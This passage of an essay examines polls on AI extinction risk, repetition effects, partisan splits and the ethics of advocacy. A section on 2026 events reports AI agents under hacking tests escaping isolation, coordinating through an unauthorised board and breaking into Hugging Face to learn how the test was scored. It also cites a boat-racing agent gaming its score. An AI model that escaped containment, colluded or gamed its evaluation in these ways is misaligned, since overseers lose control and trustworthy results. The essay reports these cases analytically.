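| Liberals, 42% to 61% | 0.48 | about 15 times | nearly 400 times |

The first row covers about seven months. Someone who had encountered the claim 20 times by December 2024 would need to have encountered it 60 times by the following June if repetition affects it as it affects trivia, or 200 times if repetition affects it as it affects headlines. The second row covers about three years. Someone who had barely heard of the risk in 2023 could conceivably have encountered it 15 times as often since, but a 400-fold increase is not conceivable for most people. Even these figures understate the encounters needed, because they ignore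 fading and because judged truth in Hassan and Barber's experiments flattened faster than a logarithmic curve.

The arithmetic sets a rough limit on how much repetition alone could raise concern. It doesn't show that repetition caused any of the rise, because arguments, trusted speakers and events can also move opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation. It also assumes that repetition affects concern the same way it affects people's judgments of whether a claim is true, which nobody has established.

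### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals were if anything slightly less worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

An influence that affected everyone equally can't explain the different shifts among liberals and conservatives. If conservatives had moved by the same 0.48 standard deviations as liberals, 64% of them would now be concerned. Repetition should affect both groups roughly equally. In the climate experiments by Jiang and colleagues, it raised people's belief in claims from the opposing side as well as their own.

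Other polls help to date the split, though they ask different questions or divide people by party instead of ideology:

| Date | Subject of concern | Groups | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI ending humanity | Liberals, conservatives | 42% | 45% |
| Early 2026 | "A technology" ending humanity | Democrats, Republicans | 46% | 37% |
| Spring 2026 | AI ending humanity | Democrats, Republicans | 52% | 48% |
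| September 2026 | AI ending humanity | Liberals, conservatives | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | AI risks "very serious" | Democrats, Republicans | 53% | 29% |

YouGov asked the second of these questions without naming AI, and the last comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. collected data in October 2025 and also found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. These polls suggest that most of the divide opened during 2026, perhaps after the spring, when the gap between the parties was only 4 points and could have been due to chance.

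By September, voters had political cues to follow. Common Dreams quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to stop AI doing grave harm. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Donald Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over other countries, including China. Someone who wants to keep that lead has a reason to play down the danger of competing for it, even if no politician has told them to.

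The timing is too close to show that politicians' cues came first, and politicians may have been following their voters. Liberals and conservatives also read and watch different news, so liberals may have seen the warnings more often, in which case repetition could have contributed to the split. Concern among conservatives could also have stayed flat because two effects cancelled out, with warnings raising it and party loyalty lowering it. Polls that recorded both what people had read and how they vote could help separate these possibilities.

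### The events of 2026

Some of the rise may be a reasonable response to events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

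One argument for extinction risk is that systems trained to score well will get around the limits people set for them, and that large numbers of them might cooperate to do it. Both happened on a small scale in the break-in, so a careful person should consider the extinction claim somewhat more likely because of it.

Even modest evidence could explain the polls. Suppose people's estimates of the risk centre on 5%, with about two thirds between 0.7% and 28%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 would move a person from 5% to 12%. If everyone updated by that ratio, and if concern tracks these estimates, the public would shift by 0.48 standard deviations, as far as liberals did. The smaller rise from 36% to 43% would require a ratio of only 1.4. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether people had good reasons for it.

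The break-in can't have caused the rise in 2025, and it came after the last full reading in the table of seven polls. It could explain part of the increase in concern among liberals if most of that increase came after July. It does not explain why concern did not change among conservatives, who could read about the same break-in.

Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings followed in September, and they deserve some weight as testimony from insiders. Brumfiel (2026) wrote on 15 September, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls later that month found most Americans worried, but their questions were worded too differently from YouGov's to show a jump from 45%.

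Each warning also led others to repeat it. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, the local northern California news site Lost Coast Outpost quoted it in *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) and asked readers the question in the title. The article gave them no new evidence about AI beyond Coxon's word, though readers who had missed the post did learn that an insider had said this.

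Future polls may distinguish repetition from evidence better than past ones have. The effect of familiarity fades, but a person who became more worried because 700 agents attacked a company has no reason to become less worried when news coverage declines. If YouGov's figures drop back during a few months with little AI news, that will count somewhat in favour of repetition. It won't be conclusive, because people forget good reasons too, and the effect of the persuasive conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues had also mostly gone within ten months.

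### The charge that campaigns manufactured the concern

Some critics think a campaign produced the public's worry. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued this since 2023. She says donors from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, spent about half a billion dollars building a network of institutes, fellowships and advocacy groups devoted to extinction risk. In her view, these groups supply journalists with experts and quotations and test messages on the public, as advertisers do. Journalists then report the result as if a scientific consensus had formed by itself. She calls the worry a panic, one of many that people have had about technology.

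Others blame AI companies for the rise in concern. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that large technology firms were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. In this view, frightened legislators would pass rules that only large firms could afford to follow. Companies that warn their product might end the world also advertise how powerful it is.

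The critics are right about much of this. Rich donors have funded much of the work on AI safety, and the Existential Risk Observatory tested articles and videos to see which ones alarmed people most. Organisations that share a funder and an argument are also not independent sources.

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by large technology firms. Coxon's resignation is similarly hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings are publicity. Others reply that donors who sincerely believed in the danger would fund exactly this kind of work, so the funding can't show that the belief is insincere. People with money in AI also offer reassurance, as Andreessen Horowitz did to the House of Lords.

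The polls offer some evidence on whether the money changed public opinion. The campaign that Weiss-Blatt describes was well under way in 2023, and in May of that year the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Over the next eighteen months, concern fell by 10 points. A campaign that could create concern at will should have prevented that drop. A critic could answer that concern would have fallen further without the campaign, or that the campaign was really aimed at politicians. Publicity might also have raised the April 2023 figure of 46%, because pollsters conducted that survey soon after the letter calling for a pause.

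YouGov ran a small experiment on that letter. It randomly split its second April 2023 sample into thirds and asked each group a different version of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question simply described the pause. It was 61% when the question added that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and cited their fears, and 60% when it also gave the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks. With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. One more mention of the letter and its backers made little difference, but many respondents had probably heard of it already, so the experiment can't show what effect the original publicity had.

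## How to read a poll about AI and extinction

YouGov's figures from different years can reasonably be compared because the question hardly changed. Other pollsters have asked quite different questions, and their results vary much more than YouGov's did over three years. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. A Politico poll that month, reported by The Express Tribune, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. A year earlier, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% thought it likely that AI would do so. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives a figure of only 27% from a poll for the online magazine *The Argument*. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Britons to name likely causes of extinction, 9% mentioned AI.

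These are the questions behind the figures, with the pollsters' own words in quotation marks:

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
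| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| *The Argument* | Same poll | Same sample | Most important issues | 6% put AI in their top two |
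| Rethink Priorities | 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |

Chance explains little of this gap, since samples of this size have margins of error of about 2 to 4 points. A change of mood doesn't explain it either. The 27% came seven months after the 53%, but concern in YouGov's series was about the same in spring 2026 as in mid-2025. *The Argument* surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, which may account for a few points. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the pollsters' questions and answer options.

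### Being concerned and thinking it likely

Poll questions about concern give higher figures than questions about likelihood, because people can worry about something they think is very unlikely. For example, people can worry about their house burning down, and buy insurance, even if they doubt it will ever happen.

Poll answers are also ambiguous. YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Some people will say how worried they are, given how likely they think it is. Others will say how bad it would be if it happened, and nearly everyone thinks it would be very bad. Still others may say "very concerned" because they want the government to take AI seriously.

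Quinnipiac's wording is easier still to accept, because "could potentially threaten" covers even a very small risk.

People also say they are concerned about most of the things pollsters mention. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, 80% of 1,397 adults were concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). When YouGov asked about technology's effects early that year, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, compared with 41% about a technology ending the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% probably partly reflects general unease about AI. Some of those people may also have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than a runaway system, since 52% of the sample worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about autonomous AI agents.

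Polls that ask for a probability are more informative. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who says 15% could consistently tell Quinnipiac they are very concerned, tell Politico the risk is moderate, and tell *The Argument* that extinction isn't likely, so the figures of 73%, 63% and 27% could all describe the same public.

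### The answers people could choose

That doesn't explain why two polls about likelihood got 53% and 27%. The wording may explain some of the gap, because "destroy humanity" could mean ruining human life as we know it, whereas "go extinct" is more definite. The Yahoo/YouGov question also made it easy to say yes.

Yahoo/YouGov gave people five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely. For instance, 61% thought AI was likely to keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both predictions likely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a computer virus can be hard to control without being intelligent. But many of these people were probably showing what survey researchers call acquiescence, or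 agreement bias, which is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

A pollster could measure this bias by asking a random half of the sample about the opposite prediction, that humanity will survive AI. If 53% of one half called destruction likely and 60% of the other half called survival likely, the total of 113% would show that some people would agree with whichever statement they were given.

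The published answers also don't include "not sure". On the previous question, whether AI's overall effect on humanity would be positive or negative, 13% weren't sure. If the same share had no idea whether AI would destroy humanity and split evenly when they had to choose, they would account for 6 or 7 points of the 53% who called it likely. Only 47% had said AI's effect would be mostly negative, so at least 6% called the destruction of humanity likely without having given that answer.

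Politico's majority depends on including people who chose "moderate". In its poll, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", while Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The two strongest answers total 37%. People can take "moderate" to mean almost any probability, and it is a comfortable choice for someone without a firm view.

### Questions that borrow an expert statement

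Some pollsters ask people whether they agree with the sentence that AI scientists and executives signed in 2023. Rethink Priorities did this in the United States and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. But the sentence says that AI poses a risk of extinction, that reducing that risk should be a global priority, and that it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person could accept one of these claims and reject another.

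Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey, which asked people to explain their answers. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.) This time 31% disagreed. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, and many objected to the comparison, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Another 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet. Only 23% said AI would not cause extinction, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, though others may have thought so without writing it down.

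Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may well think it deserves to be a global priority. A sentence that hundreds of experts with differing views were willing to sign is also likely to be acceptable to most of the public.

### Lists, blank spaces and top issues

Rethink Priorities gave its British respondents three blank spaces, so nobody mentioned AI unless it occurred to them. Climate change came up most often, at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. AI, at 9%, came up less often than asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25%.

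In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who later named it unprompted. Only 38% picked climate change, a smaller share than later named it unprompted, partly because people picked about two causes each from the list but usually filled all three blanks when naming their own. Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why AI did better on a list. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but worry that naming it would look silly.

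A list also makes people choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans three choices from a similar list. Just 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war. Two months later, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo/YouGov poll said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Republicans chose AI from the August list slightly more often than Democrats (18% against 12%), but this doesn't show that they feared it more. Most Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, which only 12% of Republicans picked.

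Questions about the most important issue measure salience, which is how highly people rank a subject when nobody has singled it out. According to Jain, 27% of voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. Only the remaining 2%, about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, ranked AI that high, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

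Voters who say they fear AI may mean it even if they don't rank it as a top issue. Puck (2026) found in July 2026 that 4% of voters ranked AI first or second, but only 6% ranked the environment and climate change that high, and plenty of people believe in climate change. Voters may think the danger is distant, or that politicians can't do much about it. Jain also argues that opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. For example, polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer for it in 2022.

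Open questions can even show a different trend. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports what voters said when asked to give their views on AI in their own words. The share who said they were afraid or called AI dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in the later poll.

### Answers made up on the spot

Many people have never thought about whether AI will end humanity, but they will usually answer if a pollster asks. The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

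Converse concluded that many answers were non-attitudes, which people made up to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. When asked whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, people answered as if a small group had firm opinions and everyone else was guessing. If 65% of people repeat their answer, and those without firm opinions repeat theirs half the time by chance, about 30% have a firm opinion. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that a vague question can make firm opinions look unstable, because people interpret it differently each time. Both problems could affect a question about whether AI will "destroy humanity".

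John Zaller gave a less harsh account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, most people lack a settled opinion but hold a mixture of "considerations", reasons that might incline them one way or the other. When a pollster asks a question, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

A simplified version shows how much this could matter. Suppose a woman thinks of three considerations when a pollster asks whether she is concerned about AI ending humanity, and answers with the majority of them. If each has a probability *p* of being a worrying one, the chance that she says she is concerned is:

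*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

In a quiet month, *p* might be 0.4, which gives a 35% chance. After a week of headlines about rogue AI, worrying thoughts come to mind more easily, so *p* might rise to 0.6 and the chance to 65%, even if she has learned nothing new about AI. When the headlines stop, her answer will tend to drift back. In a country of people like her, a pollster would see concern rise from 35% to 65% and then fall again.

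These numbers are invented, but they show how exposure could change a poll's results without creating a settled belief. This differs from the illusory truth effect because she only has to think of the extinction claim when she answers, even if it feels no truer to her. Exposure can also push answers the other way, since someone who has just read that the warnings are marketing will probably think of that first.

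Politico's interviews began on 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic, when the warnings must have been fresh in many people's minds. Some may also have learned something new from the coverage.

### Signs of a settled belief

A poll's total can hold steady even if people haven't made up their minds. If everyone were like the woman in the example, polls in quiet months would always find about 35% concerned, but a person who said they were concerned in one interview would have only a 35% chance of saying so in the next. If 35% of people held a firm belief, the total would be the same, but nearly all of those people would repeat their answer.

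To tell these situations apart, researchers need panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 members of an online panel about AI in early 2026, asked 1,320 members the same core questions that summer, and published the totals for each survey. It would be more useful to know whether people who took part in both surveys changed their answers. The best gap between interviews would be a few months without much AI news.

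Willingness to give something up is another sign, but the polls test it only weakly. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. But most respondents would hardly notice slower development, so they give up little by supporting it. Support was lower for stronger measures. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

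A stricter test would use the respondent's own money. Researchers could pay people ten dollars for a survey and let them give some of it to a group working on AI safety or to an unrelated charity. People who say they are worried and then give to the AI safety group probably mean what they say. Refusing is weaker evidence, because someone may believe in the danger but doubt that a few dollars would help.

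Neither test would show where a belief came from, because people can hold a belief for years, and make sacrifices for it, even if they believe it only because they have heard it repeatedly.

### Polls as news

A news story about a poll repeats the extinction claim to everyone who reads it, often in stronger words than the pollster used. Quinnipiac asked about concern, but International Business Times said in its headline that Americans "fear" AI could threaten human survival. The people in Politico's 63% said the risk was at least moderate, but they "fear AI could end humanity" in the Common Dreams headline and are "terrified" in Landymore's. The news also spreads abroad. The day after Quinnipiac published its results, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) told Turkish readers how 1,202 Americans had answered.

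People who read news stories about these polls see the claim that AI could cause human extinction repeated with hardly any argument for it. They also learn that most other people seem to believe it, though many of those people probably got their opinion from the same news. If a pollster then interviews these readers, their answers may partly reflect the previous poll. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but it is probably small, since repeated headlines have had small effects in experiments.

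### Questions to ask of any poll

The Yahoo/YouGov poll is a good one to practise reading. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* summarized it as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day.

- **Did the pollster ask about worry, likelihood or priority?** Likelihood. The 53% doesn't show how much people worry about AI destroying humanity, or whether it affects how they vote.
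- **What exactly would have to happen, and by when?** AI would have to "destroy humanity" at some point in the future. Someone who expects this in a thousand years could call it likely, and so could someone who expects AI to ruin human life without ending it.
- **Which answers could people give?** They chose from four levels of likelihood, and the results show nobody as unsure. Only 20% said "very likely", and the other 34% said "somewhat likely" (the total is 53% because of rounding).
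- **What had people just read?** They had answered questions about addiction to chatbots and romance with them. In the published order, the prediction came straight after one about humans losing control of AI.
- **What else did the same people agree with?** Most also said that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and that it would probably help to cure cancer and stop climate change.
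- **Would they give the same answer again, or act on it?** The poll can't show this, because each person answered once and the questions about AI didn't mention any cost.

It would be more accurate to say that in October 2025, about half of Americans, given four answers to choose from, said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity one day.

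## What honest advocacy requires

Someone who believes that AI could end humanity will want other people to hear about it, probably more than once. Each repetition may make the claim seem a little truer to people who have learned nothing new. Repeating that the risk is hype may have the same effect. Advocates on either side aren't lying if they believe what they say, but people can mislead or manipulate others without lying, so sincerity isn't enough to make repetition honest.

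### Whether repetition is manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes something manipulative. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), most accounts describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Repetition partly fits this definition. Anyone can notice that a slogan keeps coming up, but people underestimate how much the repetition sways them, and explaining the effect doesn't remove it. Still, many influences that bypass reason seem harmless. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the employer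 almost no information about what they are like at work, yet few people would call this manipulative.

Advocates can't discuss a subject for years without some repetition, but that doesn't justify repeating a claim in order to make it feel true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, which defenders justify by arguing that something has to go there. It compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

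Trickery means leading someone to hold a false belief, feel an unsuitable emotion or accept a bad reason. Claudia Mills, for example, describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Repeating a sincere claim under one's own name isn't trickery, but arranging for ten apparently unconnected people to post it is, because readers will mistake one opinion for ten.

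Nagging is the usual example of manipulation by pressure. A parent may buy a teenager a phone just to stop the requests. A headline is too easy to ignore to count as this kind of pressure. Daily calls to a legislator's office come closer, though they pressure the legislator to act rather than to believe anything.

Michael Klenk gives a better account of what can be wrong with repetition. He thinks people manipulate others when they try to influence them without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. Suppose two campaigners publish the same sentence equally often. The first repeats it because new readers arrive every day, and links to the argument each time. The second has found that eight showings raise agreement, and would use any sentence that had the same effect. On Klenk's account, only the second is manipulating people. By this standard, repeating a claim is honest if the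 advocate believes it, makes the reasons for it easy to find, and would be willing to tell the audience why they are hearing it again.

Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. People who think AI may kill everyone could use the same excuse, but the interrogator knows there is a bomb, whereas the advocate and the audience disagree about whether the danger exists. People who expect AI to cure cancer could use the excuse too, by saying that more people will die with every year of delay.

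### Methods that favour the truth

In the Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander offers another way to judge methods of persuasion. He calls a method symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, as violence, rhetoric and engaging documentaries do. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, people who are right can produce better evidence. People who rely on symmetric methods can win only "by coincidence", because they happen to have better film-makers or speakers.

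Repetition raises belief in false trivia as much as in true trivia, and in the climate experiments by Jiang and colleagues, it raised belief in both sides' claims.

Messages about expert consensus are harder to classify. They favour the truth to the extent that experts are usually right, the experts judged independently, and the advocate counts them fairly. None of these conditions is easy to establish for AI extinction risk.

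Argument does not automatically favour the truth either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

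| Version of the AI model | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary safeguards, free to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary safeguards, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and listeners rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Telling it to be accurate cut its success at spreading them by nearly two thirds and made little difference to debunking. So the advantage for truth came mainly from restricting what the model could say rather than from listeners' ability to spot falsehoods.

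The remaining 4.6 points suggest that honesty requires more than avoiding false statements. With the instruction, about 6% of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 23% without it. A selection of mostly accurate facts can evidently mislead people.

Rebuttal also helped. In the first study, after a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Argument is therefore more likely to lead people to the truth when speakers check their facts and someone can answer them.

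### The case for repeating a warning, and against it

The best defence of repetition is that people are busy and a warning they never hear can't help them. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the research firm Engagious found that most people in its focus groups had not heard about the break-in. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap" between campaigners and the public. Staying silent can also be a moral failing. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as too much influence over others, and her example of the opposite vice, too little influence, is letting a guest drive home drunk.

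Opponents also repeat their claims, and they have plenty of money to do it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million. Alexander himself accepts that people should use symmetric methods when the other side does, as long as they don't mistake those methods for a lasting solution.

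The case against repetition is that it reduces trust and produces beliefs that the next campaign can undo. In the microcredit study by Koch and Zerback, readers trusted a speaker less once they noticed the repetition. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found a similar effect for another technique in experiments in the United States and Britain. When people learned that a campaign had used AI to contact voters, they considered this less legitimate, which reduced their trust. Neither study involved years of warnings about a real danger, so how much trust AI campaigners would lose through repetition is unknown.

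A belief based on familiarity is also easy to displace, because the person who holds it has no answer to a rival slogan. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of argument fade as well, but someone who remembers a reason can return to it and check it.

These considerations support repeating a warning until people have heard and understood it, but give much less support to repeating it to the same audience afterwards. By then, another repetition would add little belief, judging by Hassan and Barber's experiments, and might still reduce trust. Openness need not make advocacy much less persuasive, judging by the open conversations in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

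### Leading with jobs and children

Some campaigners think they should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call everything important.

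Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children.

The test shows which messages people preferred, but not which ones changed their beliefs or led them to act. A message can come last in such a comparison and still persuade people. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

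Events may have changed the answer since then. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups are small, so the break-in may not fully explain the change. The firm recommends starting with present harms, then describing the break-in, and finally discussing future catastrophe.

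ControlAI talks about extinction from the start. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the organization briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 backed its campaign. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be unusually receptive, and nobody tried a different message on a comparable group. Still, the result suggests that talking about extinction doesn't always put people off.

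Even if leading with jobs works better, it may not be honest for someone whose main worry is extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that it isn't honest and that audiences notice. He says that when people argue from a concern they consider secondary, their reasoning tends to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He adds that measures against deepfakes or job losses would not stop companies from building an AI that kills everyone. His evidence that frankness works comes mostly from his own conversations with politicians, who may be more candid with him than voters would be.

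Katja Grace, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey of AI experts, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) that the two concerns often overlap completely. People get resources and influence by earning wages, investing, making alliances and persuading others. If AI systems with their own goals did all of this better, people would lose their jobs as part of losing power in general. Grace compares asking which concern matters more to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. Someone who accepts this argument can honestly lead with jobs. But it applies to AI systems that can outcompete people at nearly everything, so it doesn't make every call-centre layoff a sign of extinction risk.

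The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a useful rule for democratic persuasion: people should not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. A campaigner who fears both unemployment and extinction can therefore begin with unemployment, but one who thinks the fear of unemployment is exaggerated cannot use it to recruit people.

People also want to know what they are being recruited for, so accepting the reason isn't always enough. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that campaigners had to take "side roads" to reach it. Suppose a campaigner invites parents to a meeting about chatbots and children, then asks them to sign a petition against training larger AI models. If the petition would do little for their children, the campaigner has misled them, even if every statement at the meeting was true.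 The campaigner could avoid this by explaining the wider aim before asking for signatures, or by offering a petition that would protect children whether or not the extinction risk is real.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that a widely reported suicide can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". This advice relies on the mistake they have just identified. A campaigner can tell such a story honestly by also saying how often the harm is known to happen, or that nobody knows.

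### Practices that the experiments support

Advocates should give a reason whenever they say AI could kill everyone, because the claim alone leaves listeners with nothing to examine. For example, they could argue that an AI system would resist being switched off, which listeners can dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people, like AI systems, were more persuasive when they made more claims that could be checked. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people, so advocates have to check their facts before they speak.

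Advocates should also invite people to judge the claim when they first hear it. A speaker could ask, "Does that sound right to you, and what would change your mind?" The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues suggests that this protects people from the effect of repetition, at least for a day or two. Advocates who do this give up some of the belief that repetition alone would have produced, but the belief that remains is more likely to rest on reasons.

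When advocates cite supporters, they should say how many independent sources there are, because readers often give one expert cited four times almost as much weight as four experts. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. An advocate summarizing this honestly would mention that the employees signed a single text and worked for a small group of companies, and would say what they asked for, since someone can want slower development without thinking extinction is likely. Transformer describes an eight-week fellowship that helps online creators make content about AI safety. If ten of its graduates make the same argument on social media, they are not ten independent sources.

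Advocates who cite a probability should also give the range of estimates. In September 2026, Axios described the odds that alarmed the public as 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher". A fuller account would include the 5% median from the 2023 survey and mention that some experts put the risk close to zero. Adding this information can make people less worried, as AI Impacts found when it tested the argument from expert opinion. An advocate who leaves out the median for that reason is hiding evidence that the audience would want.

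Advocates should correct their own side's errors and offer a true example in place of the false story. Someone who has told the story of the drone that killed its operator could say, "The Air Force never ran that simulation. A real case is OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which went in circles to score points and never finished the race." The warehouse experiments support offering a replacement like this. The boat example is less frightening, and the advocate shouldn't try to make it sound scarier.

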